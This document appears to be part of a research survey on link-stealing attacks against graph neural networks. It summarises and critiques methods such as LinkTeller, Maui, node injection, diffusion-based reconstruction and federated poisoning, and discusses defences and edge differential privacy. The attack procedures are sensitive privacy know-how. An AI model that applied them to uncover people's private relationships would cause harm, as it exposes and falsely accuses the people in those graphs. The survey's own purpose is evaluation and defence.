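The text in citation graphs is usually reduced to word counts, which discard most of it. Guan, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models for Link Stealing Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks*, used a language model for the attack. They gave the model the titles and abstracts of two papers, along with the GNN's scores for each, and asked whether the papers were linked. Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023, replied that it couldn't tell, but after fine-tuning on known links it could tell whether two papers were linked.

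In the stronger of their two settings, the attacker knows 2,000 links each in Cora and Citeseer, 5,000 in Pubmed and 30,000 in ogbn-arxiv. They call this setting white-box, though the attacker can't see the model's weights. The table gives the percentage of pairs each method classified correctly; guessing would get 50%. The first three rows use a conventional classifier trained on known links.

| | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed | ogbn-arxiv |
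|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features, no queries | 80.5 | 77.8 | 83.7 | 81.1 |
| Scores | 87.3 | 90.9 | 83.0 | 90.9 |
| Features and scores | 87.8 | 85.9 | 86.7 | 91.2 |
| Language model with text and scores | 90.3 | 93.3 | 94.1 | 97.5 |

The classifier that never queries the model is right about 80% of the time. Adding the GNN's scores raises accuracy by 7 to 13 points on three of the graphs but doesn't improve it on Pubmed, which agrees with the results for inductive models.

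Guan and colleagues attribute the results in the last row to the language model's use of text. They are probably right, but they didn't run the language model on the text alone, so the table can't show whether the GNN-based scores were necessary. On Pubmed, where the scores were no better than the features, the language model beat the best conventional classifier by more than seven points, and it's hard to see where that gain came from other than the abstracts. A language model fine-tuned only on ogbn-arxiv also got 89.9% on Cora, more than any conventional classifier trained on Cora itself. It had apparently learned textual patterns shared by papers that cite each other, which anyone with the abstracts could exploit.

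In the weaker setting, the attacker knows no links. Guan and colleagues fine-tuned the language model to answer whether two papers belong to the same category, then prompted it to predict links. Its accuracy was 86.8% on Cora and 90.5% on Citeseer, less than four points below the version trained on real links. Accuracy dropped more on Pubmed and ogbn-arxiv, to 79.4% and 88.3%.

Features predict edges much less accurately in this setting, with at most 58.6% correct on Cora, because the attacker can only measure the distance between two nodes' word counts. The same features gave 80.5% when a classifier could learn from known edges. A GNN can therefore appear to leak far more than the features do because the comparison made poor use of the features.

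A follow-up study, *Large Language Models Merging for Enhancing the Link Stealing Attack* (Guan, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), lets several attackers cooperate without exchanging data. Each attacker fine-tunes the same language model on their own graph. They then merge the changes to its weights by dropping many of the smallest, discarding those that point in the opposite direction from the majority, and averaging the rest. The merged model also works on graphs that none of the attackers had. The study's only attack without queries is again the conventional classifier on features, so it leaves the question about text open.

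### Rebuilding the graph with a diffusion model

*DM4Steal* (Chen, Ma and Zheng, 2024) uses a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to restore the whole table of edges from a noisy version. The attacker adds random noise of different strengths to a known graph and trains the network to estimate how to undo it. To attack the operator's graph, the attacker first runs an older link-stealing method to get a rough draft, which the diffusion model then corrects in many small steps.

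Their attackers always have part of the graph or another dataset, and sometimes features as well. When the attacker had features and part of the graph, and the diffusion model started from He and colleagues' attack, the AUC rose from 0.964 to 0.992 on Cora and from 0.891 to 0.990 on ENZYMES. For an attacker with only another dataset, the same method raised the AUC from 0.708 to 0.918 on ENZYMES but lowered it slightly on AIDS, from 0.593 to 0.570. The choice of draft can matter more than the correction. *LINKTELLER*, the influence attack by Wu and colleagues, scored 0.9962 on Cora by itself and 0.9963 after the diffusion model corrected it.

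The figures for the older attack when it uses features and part of the graph exactly match those in the 2020 study on all eight datasets. Chen and colleagues probably copied them instead of running that attack on their own test pairs. If so, small differences between the methods could come from the different pairs.

All four of Chen and colleagues' baselines query the operator's model, so the comparison doesn't measure how much that model contributes. When the attacker has features and part of the graph, the diffusion model learns only from those, and the operator's model affects the result only through the rough draft. Chen and colleagues could have started from a draft based on features alone, without any queries. An AUC near 0.99 would then have meant that the attack is mostly a very good link predictor.

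### GNNs that take their features from language models

Since these attacks appeared, operators have also begun using language models. Many newer GNNs for text-rich graphs replace word counts with features from a language model, which either encodes the node's text directly or first writes an explanation of it. *Auditing Privacy Risks in LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks* tested 42 such models, combining six ways of producing features with seven kinds of GNN. The datasets included citation graphs, products and the social networks Instagram and Reddit.

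This audit uses the weakest of He and colleagues' eight attackers. The attacker has black-box access, no features and no known edges, and ranks pairs of nodes by the Manhattan or Euclidean distance between their score lists. The attacks generally had a higher AUC against GNNs with language-model features than against GNNs with older text features. The six ways of producing features gave similar results, so the increase doesn't seem to come from any particular language model.

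The audit looked for the cause on Tape-Arxiv23, a recent citation graph with 40 classes. With features from a language model called Linq, the graph neural network's internal values for linked papers moved closer together and those for unlinked papers moved further apart. Linq also raised the network's classification accuracy on that graph from 55.4% to 71.4%. Better classification would produce the same pattern by itself, because papers that cite each other often share a class. The result is still a warning for operators, because the more accurate model exposed its links more, but it isn't evidence that these models memorise more links.

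The attacker also queries the audit's main baseline, a GNN with older features. An outsider with the papers' abstracts could run them through the same language model and compare the resulting features directly. If those features predicted links as well as the GNN's scores do, restricting access to the GNN would protect very little.

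## Experiments that change the input and watch the outputs

Attacks that measure influence are less likely to mistake similar nodes for connected ones. Wu and colleagues tested the first such attack, LinkTeller, in 2021. Later attacks need less knowledge of the nodes or access the model in other ways.

### How LinkTeller works

The operator holds the edges, and the attacker is a customer who supplies the nodes' features. The attacker doesn't need a second dataset or any knowledge of the edges or the type of GNN. They slightly rescale one node's features and compare the model's scores before and after to measure that node's influence on all the others. They repeat this for each node of interest, then rank all pairs by influence and flag the highest as linked.

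The length of the flagged list depends on the attacker's guess of the graph's density, which is the share of all pairs that are linked. With $n$ nodes and a guess of $\hat{k}$, the attacker flags

$$m = \hat{k} \cdot \frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

pairs. Among 500 nodes there are 124,750 pairs, so a guess of 0.5% means flagging 624 of them. Wu and colleagues suggest estimating the density from a similar public graph. An attacker who already knows of one link can also start with a low guess and raise it until that link appears on the list.

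### Results and the effect of a wrong guess

Five of the test graphs came from the streaming platform Twitch, where edges are friendships between users. The model predicts whether a streamer uses explicit language. Wu and colleagues trained it on users in Spain and then queried it about users in other countries. They also tested PPI, a collection of graphs of interacting proteins. For each test they drew 500 nodes at random three times and averaged the results. The table gives precision and recall in percent.

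| Attacker's guess | twitch-RU | twitch-FR | PPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the true density | 95.1 / 26.0 | 97.2 / 22.7 | 99.5 / 25.9 |
| Half | 87.9 / 48.1 | 95.0 / 44.3 | 99.5 / 51.5 |
| Correct | 71.8 / 78.5 | 84.1 / 78.2 | 89.5 / 91.9 |
| Double | 43.5 / 95.0 | 51.3 / 95.3 | 49.0 / 100 |
| Four times | 22.5 / 98.1 | 26.5 / 98.3 | 24.5 / 100 |

In the French samples, about 0.53% of pairs were linked, or roughly 660. Given the correct estimate of that share, LinkTeller flagged about 620 pairs, of which about 520 were linked. Picking 620 pairs at random would have found about three linked pairs.

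A wrong guess about the graph's density changes where the attacker cuts off the ranking, but not the ranking itself. If the guess is a quarter of the true density, the list can hold only about a quarter of the links, so recall can't go much above 25%. If it is four times the true density, at least three quarters of the flagged pairs must be wrong. The results are close to both limits. An attacker can therefore guess low on purpose to get a short list of near-certain links, or guess high to avoid missing any.

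Users with few friends were no safer. Among Russian users with at most five links, LinkTeller found 92.6% of the links with the correct guess, although each sample contained only about 20 links.

Comparing scores, as in the 2020 attack by He, Jia and colleagues, found almost no edges on the same random samples. With the correct density, its precision and recall were both 0.0% on the Russian and French graphs and 0.3% on PPI. Comparing features reached 1.2% at best.

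On the Twitch graphs, though, that comparison was unfair. Wu and colleagues used the correlation distance between score lists, and the Twitch model has only two classes. The correlation between two lists of two numbers is always 1 or −1, so this distance shows only whether two users have the same predicted class. It can't rank the pairs within a class, and another distance might have done better. PPI has 121 labels, so the failure there needs a different explanation, most likely that only about one pair in 500 was linked. In a test on Cora where half the pairs were linked, comparing scores reached a precision of 86.7%, against 99.5% for LinkTeller.

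LinkTeller gets much worse when the model has a third layer. On the French graph, precision fell from 84.1% to 50.1% and recall from 78.2% to 46.6%. Wu and colleagues write that performance "only drops a little", which is hard to reconcile with these numbers. By the hop theorem, a third layer lets nodes three steps apart influence each other, so many more unlinked pairs can end up on the list.

### Edges that were never in training

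None of the Twitch friendships that LinkTeller recovered was a training edge. The model was trained on the Spanish graph, and the recovered links joined users in Russia, France and three other places. The links recovered from PPI weren't training edges either, because the tested proteins came from graphs kept out of training. The attack worked because the operator used those links for message passing when answering the query.

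An operator who receives a deletion request therefore needs to change the stored graph first. Unlearning the link from the weights while leaving it in the stored graph would give no protection against LinkTeller. A legal right limited to training edges would not have covered any of these friendships.

After the deletion, an attacker could still wrongly flag two people with friends in common as linked. Even with a correct guess of the graph's density, 28% of the pairs that LinkTeller flagged on the Russian graph were not linked.

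The tests on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed can't separate the sources in this way, because the model answered queries on its own training graph, so each edge was present both during training and at query time. LinkTeller's precision and recall were at least 99.5% on all three, but half the tested pairs were linked, and most random unlinked pairs in such sparse graphs are too far apart to influence each other.

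### An attack without the real features

In *Maui* (2024), He, King and Huang drop the requirement that the attacker know the nodes' features. The attacker needs a list of node identities and an interface that accepts features for them. The attacker gives every node the same random features, then changes one node's features at a time to find which other nodes are within its reach, which is two hops for a two-layer model.

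The attacker then tests each pair within reach separately. To measure the influence of node $j$ on node $i$, the attacker sets the features of all other nodes within reach of both to zero and queries the model. They then set $j$'s features to zero as well and query again. The change in $i$'s scores is the influence. Zeroing the surrounding nodes makes $j$'s contribution easier to detect, especially if the two are linked. In a two-layer model, if two nodes are linked, every other neighbour of either node is within reach of both, so the attacker zeroes the features of all those neighbours.

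Maui also corrects for hubs by dividing each influence on node $i$ by the largest influence any node has on $i$, before ranking pairs across the whole graph. This corrects the ranking in the earlier example, where a real link to a hub ranked below the unlinked ends of a three-account chain. All the hub's neighbours influence it equally, so each now scores 1. The ends of the chain score only 0.49, because the middle account influences each end about twice as much as the other end does.

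The table shows how well three attacks ranked all the node pairs in a graph, measured by average precision. This is the mean of the precision calculated at each true link in the ranking, and a perfect ranking scores 100.

| | LinkTeller | LinkTeller with Maui's correction | Maui |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 35.4 | 62.3 | 87.3 |
| Citeseer | 61.2 | 73.5 | 84.2 |
| Coauthor-CS | 52.6 | 75.4 | 96.2 |
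| Facebook pages | 44.4 | 67.0 | 85.5 |
| GitHub | 43.0 | 62.7 | 83.4 |
| LastFM | 45.8 | 65.3 | 87.4 |

LinkTeller had access to the real features in these tests, but Maui did not. On average, the score rises from 47 to 68 with the correction alone, and to 87 with the full attack. About half of the gain therefore comes from the correction, which is one division per pair and requires no extra queries. When an attacker looks for the contacts of one node at a time, hubs matter less and the gap is smaller, with Maui scoring 95.7 and LinkTeller 83.7.

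Maui needs many more queries than LinkTeller because it makes two for every pair of nodes within reach. For Cora, that comes to about 82,000 queries by He, King and Huang's formula for estimating how many nodes are within reach, while LinkTeller needs about 2,700. He, King and Huang also describe a faster version of Maui that zeroes random samples of nodes and measures one node's influence on many others at once.

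### Noticing and limiting suspicious queries

Wu and colleagues say that an operator could easily tell LinkTeller from normal use, because the attacker sends the same set of nodes again and again with one node slightly altered each time. The procedure as written takes two queries per node, or 1,000 for a sample of 500, though reusing the first answer would cut this to 501. They propose limiting how often anyone can query the same node. The operator would use test data to find a limit that spoils the attack but still lets ordinary customers get good predictions. They did not test this defence, and they say it comes with no guarantee.

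A limit of this kind would slow down someone mapping a whole group but would do little to protect a person whom an attacker has singled out. The attacker needs only one normal query and one altered query to measure that person's influence on everyone else in the set, and two queries on the same nodes look like a customer correcting an entry. In the scenario He, King and Huang describe, honest marketing firms also resubmit the same people's data whenever it changes.

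The content of the queries may make the attack easier to detect than their number does. The basic form of Maui sends identical features for every node and then zeros for many of them, which no real customer would do. But an attacker who knows roughly what real features look like could invent more plausible ones.

Operators can also change what the interface accepts and returns:

- If the operator rescales each node's features to a fixed total before using them, multiplying them all by $1+\Delta$ has no effect. This stops LinkTeller in its original form. It doesn't stop Maui, which sets features to zero, or an attacker who changes only some of a node's features.
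- If the operator returns only the predicted class, LinkTeller has no small changes to measure. Wu and colleagues leave open whether someone could adapt it, as others have done for attacks on image classifiers.
- If the model draws a random sample of neighbours for each query, as some versions of GraphSAGE do, the scores vary even when the input doesn't. Wu and colleagues list this as a case that LinkTeller can't handle. An attacker might still average over many queries, which is where a query limit would help.
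- If customers can send only a node's identifier, they can't alter any features, so neither attack can start.

This last restriction suits a social network that keeps its members' profiles itself. But anyone can usually join such a network, which gives an attacker another way to gain access.

### Adding a node to the graph

In *Node Injection Link Stealing Attack*, Zari, Parra-Arnau and colleagues (2023) consider an attacker who can add a node and link it to an existing target node. The attacker requests scores for a set of nodes that may include the target's neighbours. They then add a node with features of their choice, link it to the target, and request scores for the same nodes again. If a node's scores have changed by more than some threshold, the attacker concludes that it is the target's neighbour.

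This works so well on a two-layer model because, by the hop theorem, a node's features can affect scores at most two hops away. The new node's only link is to the target, so its features can reach only the target and the target's neighbours, which isolates one person's contacts. When an ordinary member edits their own profile, the changes reach the friends of all their friends at once.

What the attacker enters as features makes a large difference. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for a two-layer model.

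| Features of the added node | twitch-FR | twitch-RU | Flickr |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ones | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Highest value of each feature among nodes of other classes | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Copy of a typical node from another class | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Copy of the target | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| All zeros | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| LinkTeller, without an added node | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.32 |

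On the Twitch graphs, the attack beats LinkTeller only when the added node's features are very different from the target's. When the added node is a copy of the target, the two attacks do about equally well, so the gain on these graphs comes more from the size of the disturbance than from adding a node. On Flickr, where links connect images that share properties such as a location, adding a node helps whatever its features are. The Flickr results are less reliable, because a random sample of 500 images contains only about a dozen links.

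Even a node whose features are all zero reveals some links when attached to the target. It sends no feature values to the target, but it raises the target's number of links by one, which in a graph convolutional network changes the weights on all the target's other links. This reweighting also slightly changes the scores of nodes two hops from the target, which may be why this version makes more mistakes.

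Zari and colleagues chose each threshold by trying many values and keeping the one with the best F1 score. This requires knowing the true links, so their figures are a best case. LinkTeller had a similar advantage because it used the correct density. With three layers, their attack's precision on the French graph fell to 85.1% and its recall to 81.6%, still far above LinkTeller's 50.1% and 46.6%.

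The most effective versions are also the easiest to notice. On Twitch, an account with all 3,170 features set to one would list every game, location and streaming habit. A copy of a real user's profile would attract less attention, and it still scored 0.94 on the French graph. An operator could instead look for suspicious behaviour, such as the owner of a new account with one link requesting the scores of hundreds of strangers before and after joining. The attacker also needs a new link for every target, and Zari and colleagues doubt that mapping a whole graph this way is practical. Their experiments assume that the server creates any link on request, but if friendships have to be mutual, the target would have to accept first.

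An operator could also let a new account receive messages but not send any until someone has reviewed the account. Until then, its features would have no effect on anyone else's scores. Zari and colleagues didn't test this.

Showing users only their own scores would stop this attack, but not all attacks of its kind. In two others from 2023, *GNNBleed* and *Devil in Disguise*, the attacker links new nodes to the victims and never requests the victims' scores.

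### Poisoning a model that several parties train together

In federated training, several data holders, such as hospitals, train one model without pooling their data. Each trains on its own part of the graph and sends only the updated weights to a server, which averages them and returns the result. In *Poisoning-based Link Inference Attacks Against Federated Graph Neural Networks* (2026), Yang, Zhang and colleagues study what one dishonest participant can learn about links in the others' data.

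The participant picks a node in its own data, such as a patient, and tries to find that patient's links elsewhere. When the model is almost trained, the participant records the scores of the nodes it suspects are linked to the patient. For the next 40 rounds, it trains the model to make wrong predictions about the patient, then flags the suspected nodes whose scores changed most. It sets the threshold by running the same attack on its own part of the graph, where it knows the links.

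The participant can do the poisoning in two ways. In label flipping, it gives its patient a false label. In gradient ascent, it adjusts the weights directly to increase the model's error on the patient. Yang and colleagues class label flipping as a black-box attack that needs no tampering with the training software. But in their procedure, the participant also combines and rescales parts of the update before uploading it, which it can't do just by changing a label.

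The table shows precision in percent for graph convolutional networks with five participants, one of them dishonest. DBLP links papers to authors, conferences and terms, and IMDB links films to actors and directors. FLDetector is an existing defence that looks for participants whose updates differ from those expected from their past behaviour.

| | LinkTeller | Label flipping | Gradient ascent | Gradient ascent with FLDetector |
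|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 76.9 | 93.5 | 95.1 | 70.0 |
| Citeseer | 73.3 | 89.1 | 91.1 | 66.0 |
| Pubmed | 78.6 | 91.6 | 93.3 | 68.9 |
| DBLP | 73.9 | 86.9 | 90.2 | 64.8 |
| IMDB | 71.9 | 84.9 | 88.2 | 63.3 |

Without a defence, poisoning raised precision 13 to 18 points above LinkTeller's. With FLDetector in place, the poisoning attack's precision fell below what LinkTeller, which only sends queries, achieved on the undefended model. Yang and colleagues didn't run LinkTeller with FLDetector, but LinkTeller uploads no altered weights for the detector to find.

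The precision figures are supposed to count a node as correct only if the attacker also gets its distance right (one, two or three hops). A separate test of gradient ascent on Cora makes that hard to believe. The attack distinguished direct neighbours from unlinked nodes with an AUC of 0.982, but from nodes two hops away with an AUC of only 0.723. It seems to be much better at finding nodes near a given node than at identifying which of them are directly linked to it.

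The signal in this attack also travels differently. A false label can change the suspects' scores only by changing the model's weights, because it alters neither features nor links, and labels aren't used to calculate scores. Weights that now give the wrong answer for one patient will tend to shift the answers for similar patients too, whether or not they are linked. Yang and colleagues attribute the signal to the disturbance spreading along hidden links, but in a graph like Cora, where linked papers usually belong to the same class, similarity could produce much of the result. Testing the attack on similar but unlinked pairs, or retraining without the link in question, would show how much of the signal depends on the link itself.

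Poisoning is also hard to hide from anyone watching the model's accuracy. During gradient ascent on Cora, training accuracy fell from about 95% to 71%, and it recovered only to 83–85% after the attack ended. With FLDetector, it still fell to about 82.5%. A drop that large, starting just when the model has settled, would give the other participants reason to stop training and inspect each other's updates.

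## What the attack scores mean outside the laboratory

Most of the AUCs in the previous sections come from tests with equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs, a design that dates from the first link-stealing study in 2020. In a large real graph, unlinked pairs outnumber linked ones by hundreds or thousands to one, so an attack that rarely misclassifies a pair can still report more false links than real ones.

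### Precision in a sparse graph

A group of 500 people with 125 links among them has 124,750 possible pairs, of which about one in a thousand is linked. On Cora, Agbaje and Olufowobi measured an AUC of 0.926 for an attack that compares output scores by correlation distance, so a random unlinked pair outranks a random linked pair 7.4% of the time. If the same held for the 500 people, each true link would have about 9,200 unlinked pairs ranked above it on average.

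An attacker would act only on the top of the ranking, so Agbaje and Olufowobi also report how many true edges pass a very strict threshold. They set it so that only 0.1% of unlinked pairs pass. On Cora, 20.3% of the true edges passed. Among the 500 people, those rates give:

- about 25 correct accusations (20.3% of 125 linked pairs)
- about 125 false accusations (0.1% of 124,625 unlinked pairs)

Of the 150 pairs the attack flags, 25 are actually linked, so its precision is about 17%. In a test with 125 linked and 125 unlinked pairs, the same attack would also find 25 links but would wrongly flag only 0.125 pairs on average, for a precision of 99.5%.

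If a share $\pi$ of all pairs is linked, and the attack has a true-positive rate $T$ and a false-positive rate $F$, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi T}{\pi T + (1-\pi) F}$$

The table applies the Cora rates to groups of different density. The Facebook sample, with 1,034 users and 27,380 links, comes from *Disparate Vulnerability in Link Inference Attacks against Graph Neural Networks* (Zhong, Yu and colleagues, 2023).

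| Where the attacker searches | Share of pairs linked | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced test | 50% | 99.5% |
| Facebook sample | 5.1% | 92% |
| All of Cora | 0.15% | 23% |
| The 500 people | 0.1% | 17% |
| VK's social graph | 0.00015% | 0.03% |

The average VK user has about 289 links. An attacker who compared that user with everyone else on the network would correctly identify 59 of those links, but would also wrongly flag 194,000 strangers. In a small, close-knit group, most of the links the attacker flagged would be real. The actual rates will differ from graph to graph, so the table shows only the effect of density.

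Attackers who already suspect a link can be more confident in a flag. At these rates, a flag multiplies the odds of a link by 203, so someone who thought a link had a one-in-ten chance would be 96% sure after seeing the flag. A balanced test corresponds to an attacker who thought the link was as likely as not before querying the model. But people usually suspect a link because two people share a workplace or have friends in common, which can also make the model's scores for them similar. The false-positive rate for such pairs is probably well above 0.1%.

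The 0.1% false-alarm rate is also a rough estimate. Agbaje and Olufowobi's timing figures list 1,056 pairs for Cora. If half of them are unlinked, 0.1% of those is about half a pair, so the threshold in effect sits just above the highest-scoring unlinked pair. Even with no false alarms among 528 pairs, the true rate could be nearly 0.6%, which would mean wrongly flagging about 700 pairs of the 500 people as linked.

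### Telling neighbours from near-neighbours

Random unlinked pairs are usually far apart in the graph, which makes them easy to reject. Song, Kabir and Mehnaz (2025), in *GNNBleed*, used a harder test. They picked 100 target nodes in each of seven graphs and measured how well each attack separated a target's neighbours from all the nodes exactly two hops away. The graphs came from Twitch, the music service LastFM and the photo site Flickr.

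The attack that compares output scores reached an F1 score of only about 0.2. The attacker in this test flags exactly as many pairs as there are true links, so about four out of five flagged pairs were not linked. LinkTeller scored above 0.8 against graph convolutional networks but only about 0.5 against graph attention networks, which learn how much weight to give each neighbour. Its AUC against the attention networks was still between 0.92 and 0.94 on five of the seven graphs. An attack can therefore have a high AUC even when about half the pairs it flags are not linked.

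Song and colleagues' own attack scored above 0.8 against all four kinds of GNN they tested. The attacker adds three accounts, linking one to the target and two to the target's suspected contact. They alter the features of one of the two accounts linked to the contact, then measure how much the model's scores for the other two added accounts change. They divide the change for the account linked to the target by the change for the second account linked to the contact, which corrects for how strongly the contact's node passes messages on.

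The alteration has to travel three hops to reach the target's new account if the two victims are linked, and four if they only share a neighbour. Song and colleagues attacked models with four layers and, in a further test, three. By the hop theorem, a two-layer model, like those in most earlier experiments, would not carry the change that far, so this attack would find nothing.

Other people's activity also makes these attacks less accurate. On an unchanging LastFM graph, an attacker who knew a fifth of the target's links and used them to set a threshold achieved a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.65 against a graph convolutional network. When features and links kept changing during the attack, precision fell to 0.63, even with a version of the attack that Song and colleagues had designed for changing graphs. They report F1 scores of about 0.2 for earlier methods in such conditions.

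### Edges that stand out

A low average success rate doesn't protect the people whose links do leak. Agbaje and Olufowobi argue that privacy is "fundamentally a worst-case property, not an average one", and their strongest evidence comes from ogbn-products, a graph of products. For pairs in the same predicted class, the AUC was 0.593, not much better than guessing. Yet 10.6% of the true edges passed a threshold that let through only 0.1% of unlinked pairs. Rescaling the scores separately for each class raised the share of true edges that passed to 16.0%. The test used more than 12 million pairs, so its false-positive rate is far more reliable than the one for Cora.

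PubMed shows the opposite. Its AUC was 0.873, but almost no edges passed the strict threshold. Agbaje and Olufowobi found that the model's predictions on PubMed were unusually confident, which left a tight cluster of unlinked pairs at the top of the ranking. Comparing only the two AUCs would therefore give the wrong idea of which graph is more at risk.

AUC can also be misleading about which edges within one graph are more exposed. Agbaje and Olufowobi took pairs of Cora papers in the same predicted class and grouped them by how confident the model was in its predictions. With cosine distance, the attack found 31% of edges at the strict threshold when the model was confident about both papers, and 12% when it was less confident. The AUCs were almost equal, at 0.666 for the confident group and 0.679 for the less confident one.

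These results show that some edges stand out from nearly all unlinked pairs. They don't show that an attacker searching a sparse graph could tell which guessed edges are real. They also don't show that those edges stand out because the model was trained on them. Testing that would require comparing the model with one retrained without those edges.

Even a precision of 17% can do harm. It is about 170 times the precision of random guessing among the 500 people, which may be enough for a scammer who loses little by being wrong. If an investigator or insurer acted on the list, the 125 false links would hurt people who aren't actually connected.

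### Unequal exposure

Zhong and colleagues tested whether links are easier to infer for some groups of users than for others. They trained GNNs on samples from three social networks (Facebook, Pokec and Spammer) and grouped the links by the genders of the two users. Their attacker knew 20% of the edges and used them to train a classifier on the model's scores. The table gives the attack's accuracy against a graph convolutional network. Each group had equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs, so guessing would score 0.5.

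| | Two women | A woman and a man | Two men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 0.888 | 0.875 | 0.748 |
| Pokec | 0.688 | 0.635 | 0.578 |
| Spammer | 0.561 | 0.613 | 0.786 |

Links between women were the most exposed on Facebook and Pokec but the least exposed on Spammer, so gender doesn't explain the gap. On all three networks, the most exposed group was the one in which the smallest share of possible links existed. Zhong and colleagues found the same pattern in 1,000 random subgraphs drawn from each network, while a group's size made almost no difference. This fits the earlier calculation with random features, in which a link was harder to detect when its two nodes shared many neighbours by chance.

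A minority group may be more exposed if its members have few links to each other, but not just because it is small. The balanced test removes this sparsity by using equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs. In a real search, a smaller fraction of a sparse group's pairs are linked, which lowers the attack's precision. So the group's links could be easier to distinguish in the test, even if a larger share of the links the attack reports in practice are false.

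Links between people with overlapping circles of friends were also easier to infer than links that bridge separate parts of the network. When D'Angelo and colleagues tested edges in well-connected regions, the retrained model was as easy to attack as the original, which suggests that deletion may do least for some of the most exposed links.

Zhong and colleagues chose not to compare groups at a low false-positive rate, because one threshold for the whole graph gives each group a different false-positive rate, which makes the true-positive rates hard to compare. Setting a separate threshold for each group would solve this. The differences in false-positive rates under a single threshold are worth reporting too, because they show which group would suffer the most false accusations.

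The number of links a person has matters in a similar way. Influence is weaker around well-connected people, as in the earlier example of a hub, and Song and colleagues confirmed this on LastFM. An attacker who uses a single threshold would therefore infer false links between people with few connections and their friends' friends, and miss real links to well-connected people.

In studies of exposure by class, the choice of measure can produce an impressive result that means little. Zhang and colleagues set a separate, stricter threshold for pairs of nodes in different predicted classes. On the chemical dataset PROTEINS, this raised accuracy for those pairs from 63% to 98% with cosine distance, but accuracy across all pairs rose only from 51.1% to 51.4%. The stricter threshold makes the attacker answer "unlinked" more often, which was apparently right for nearly all pairs in different classes.

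Zhang and colleagues argue that correct "unlinked" answers should count toward an attack's score because the absence of a link is confidential too. That is reasonable when someone needs to keep the answer secret whether or not a link exists. But where one pair in a thousand is linked, an attacker who always answers "unlinked" is right 99.9% of the time without learning anything.

The type of model can matter as much as the nodes' classes. On Cora, again with cosine distance, Zhang and colleagues found that the attack's AUC for pairs in different classes was 0.926 against a graph convolutional network and 0.696 against GraphSAGE. They suggest GraphSAGE's random sampling of neighbours may reduce memorisation, though they did not compare it with a retrained model.

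### Public datasets and well-informed attackers

None of the ten graphs that Zhang and colleagues used records a private relationship between people. Four are citation graphs, whose links anyone can look up, and four come from chemistry. The other two link people with similar financial traits, so the links are derived from the people's data and don't show any contact between them. The social graphs from Twitch, Facebook and Pokec are closer to what worries privacy researchers. Song and colleagues also tested a financial graph whose links record emergency financial connections between users.

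Graphs of payments or hospital contacts are harder to study because their owners have good reasons not to publish them. Results from citation graphs may not carry over to them, since papers that cite each other tend to share a subject, while a nurse and a patient need not resemble each other. Zhang and colleagues accept that comparing nodes' scores may work poorly where linked nodes differ. Influence attacks don't depend on linked nodes being similar, so a lack of similarity would not protect a hospital whose interface lets outsiders alter features.

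How researchers sample a graph also affects how realistic a test is. Many draw nodes at random and keep only the edges between them. A random half of the nodes keeps about a quarter of the edges, so each node has half as many neighbours on average. Khosla notes that contact tracers instead start from a few patients and follow their contacts, a method called snowball sampling. It produces a well-connected graph that over-represents people with many contacts. In tests of whether someone was in the training data, Khosla found that the measured risk changed with both how the graph was built and which edges were supplied at query time. These choices may also affect the measured risk for edges, but those tests did not cover it.

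Random splits also help attackers who practise on their own data. In the 2024 study of inductive models, the attacker's half of the graph came from the same source as the operator's half and had nearly the same statistics. A real attacker would probably have to practise on data about another company's users or people from another country.

Most attacks also need the full list of class probabilities, but a service may show only a label. Agbaje and Olufowobi tested the effect of returning fewer probabilities for Cora papers in the same predicted class, using a graph attention network and cosine distance. With all the probabilities, 10.4% of edges passed the strict threshold. That fell to 4.3% with only the two highest probabilities, and to about 0.1%, no better than guessing, with only the highest. An attacker could still use the labels to separate papers in different classes.

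That drop is much steeper than in the 2020 study, where returning only the two highest scores barely lowered the AUC on Citeseer. The attacker in that study already knew half the edges, so the tests are not directly comparable. Still, an operator who judged this restriction by AUC alone might wrongly conclude that it offers almost no protection.

The assumption that attackers know some edges is more plausible for some graphs than for others. Zhong and colleagues justify it by noting that many people leave their friend lists public, but a hospital has no public list of contacts. Attackers who give up one advantage tend to need another. Song and colleagues' attacker doesn't need the victims' scores but has to create accounts and link them to both victims. The attack by He, King and Huang needs no real features, but the service has to accept invented ones and answer unlimited queries.

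### Evidence from deployed systems

GNNs are in commercial use. He, King and Huang mention restaurant recommendations at Uber Eats and travel-time estimates at Google Maps. Their risks are very different because the Uber Eats graph links people to what they order, while Google's links are roads that anyone can see.

The same researchers argue that the conditions for their attack probably exist "in the wild". They cite the documentation of Amazon Neptune, a graph database service, which shows how a customer can change a node's features and request a new prediction from a trained model. Their attack needs no other access. A company that queries its own graph learns nothing it couldn't look up, so the risk arises when an operator gives the same interface to a client who isn't allowed to see the edges. The documentation doesn't show how often this happens.

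A web search for attacks on deployed services found only laboratory studies, and no documented case of someone using a GNN's outputs to uncover a private link. The search did not cover news archives or incident databases, so such a case may exist.

The lack of known cases is weak evidence that these attacks are rare, because successful attacks would be hard to notice. Comparing scores takes only ordinary queries, and a victim whose friendship became known would have no reason to suspect a prediction service. The attacks may still be rare, since someone who wants to know a person's contacts may find it easier to read a public friend list or bribe an employee. Researchers can't easily find out from outside, because they would be probing real people's relationships without consent and would have no list of true links to check their guesses against.

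An operator has the list of training edges and can test the attack without exposing anyone. It could attack its own service through the interface its customers use, on a sample with the natural proportion of linked and unlinked pairs, and count the links wrongly reported for each group of users. Running the same test on a predictor that never queries the GNN would show how many of the links an outsider could have guessed without it.

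## Protecting all edges before training

An operator whose tests show a leak can protect every edge by adding random noise to the graph before training. If the noise is added properly, this gives a guarantee that holds against every attack, including future ones. The strength of the guarantee depends on one number, ε (epsilon), and the values that reliably stop attacks often leave a model that makes little use of the graph.

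### Edge differential privacy

Take two graphs, $G$ and $G'$, that are identical except that one has a single extra edge. Let $M$ be the whole randomised procedure that turns a graph into what an outsider can see, and let $S$ be any set of possible results. $M$ satisfies ε-edge differential privacy if, for every such pair of graphs and every $S$,

$$\Pr[M(G) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \Pr[M(G') \in S]$$

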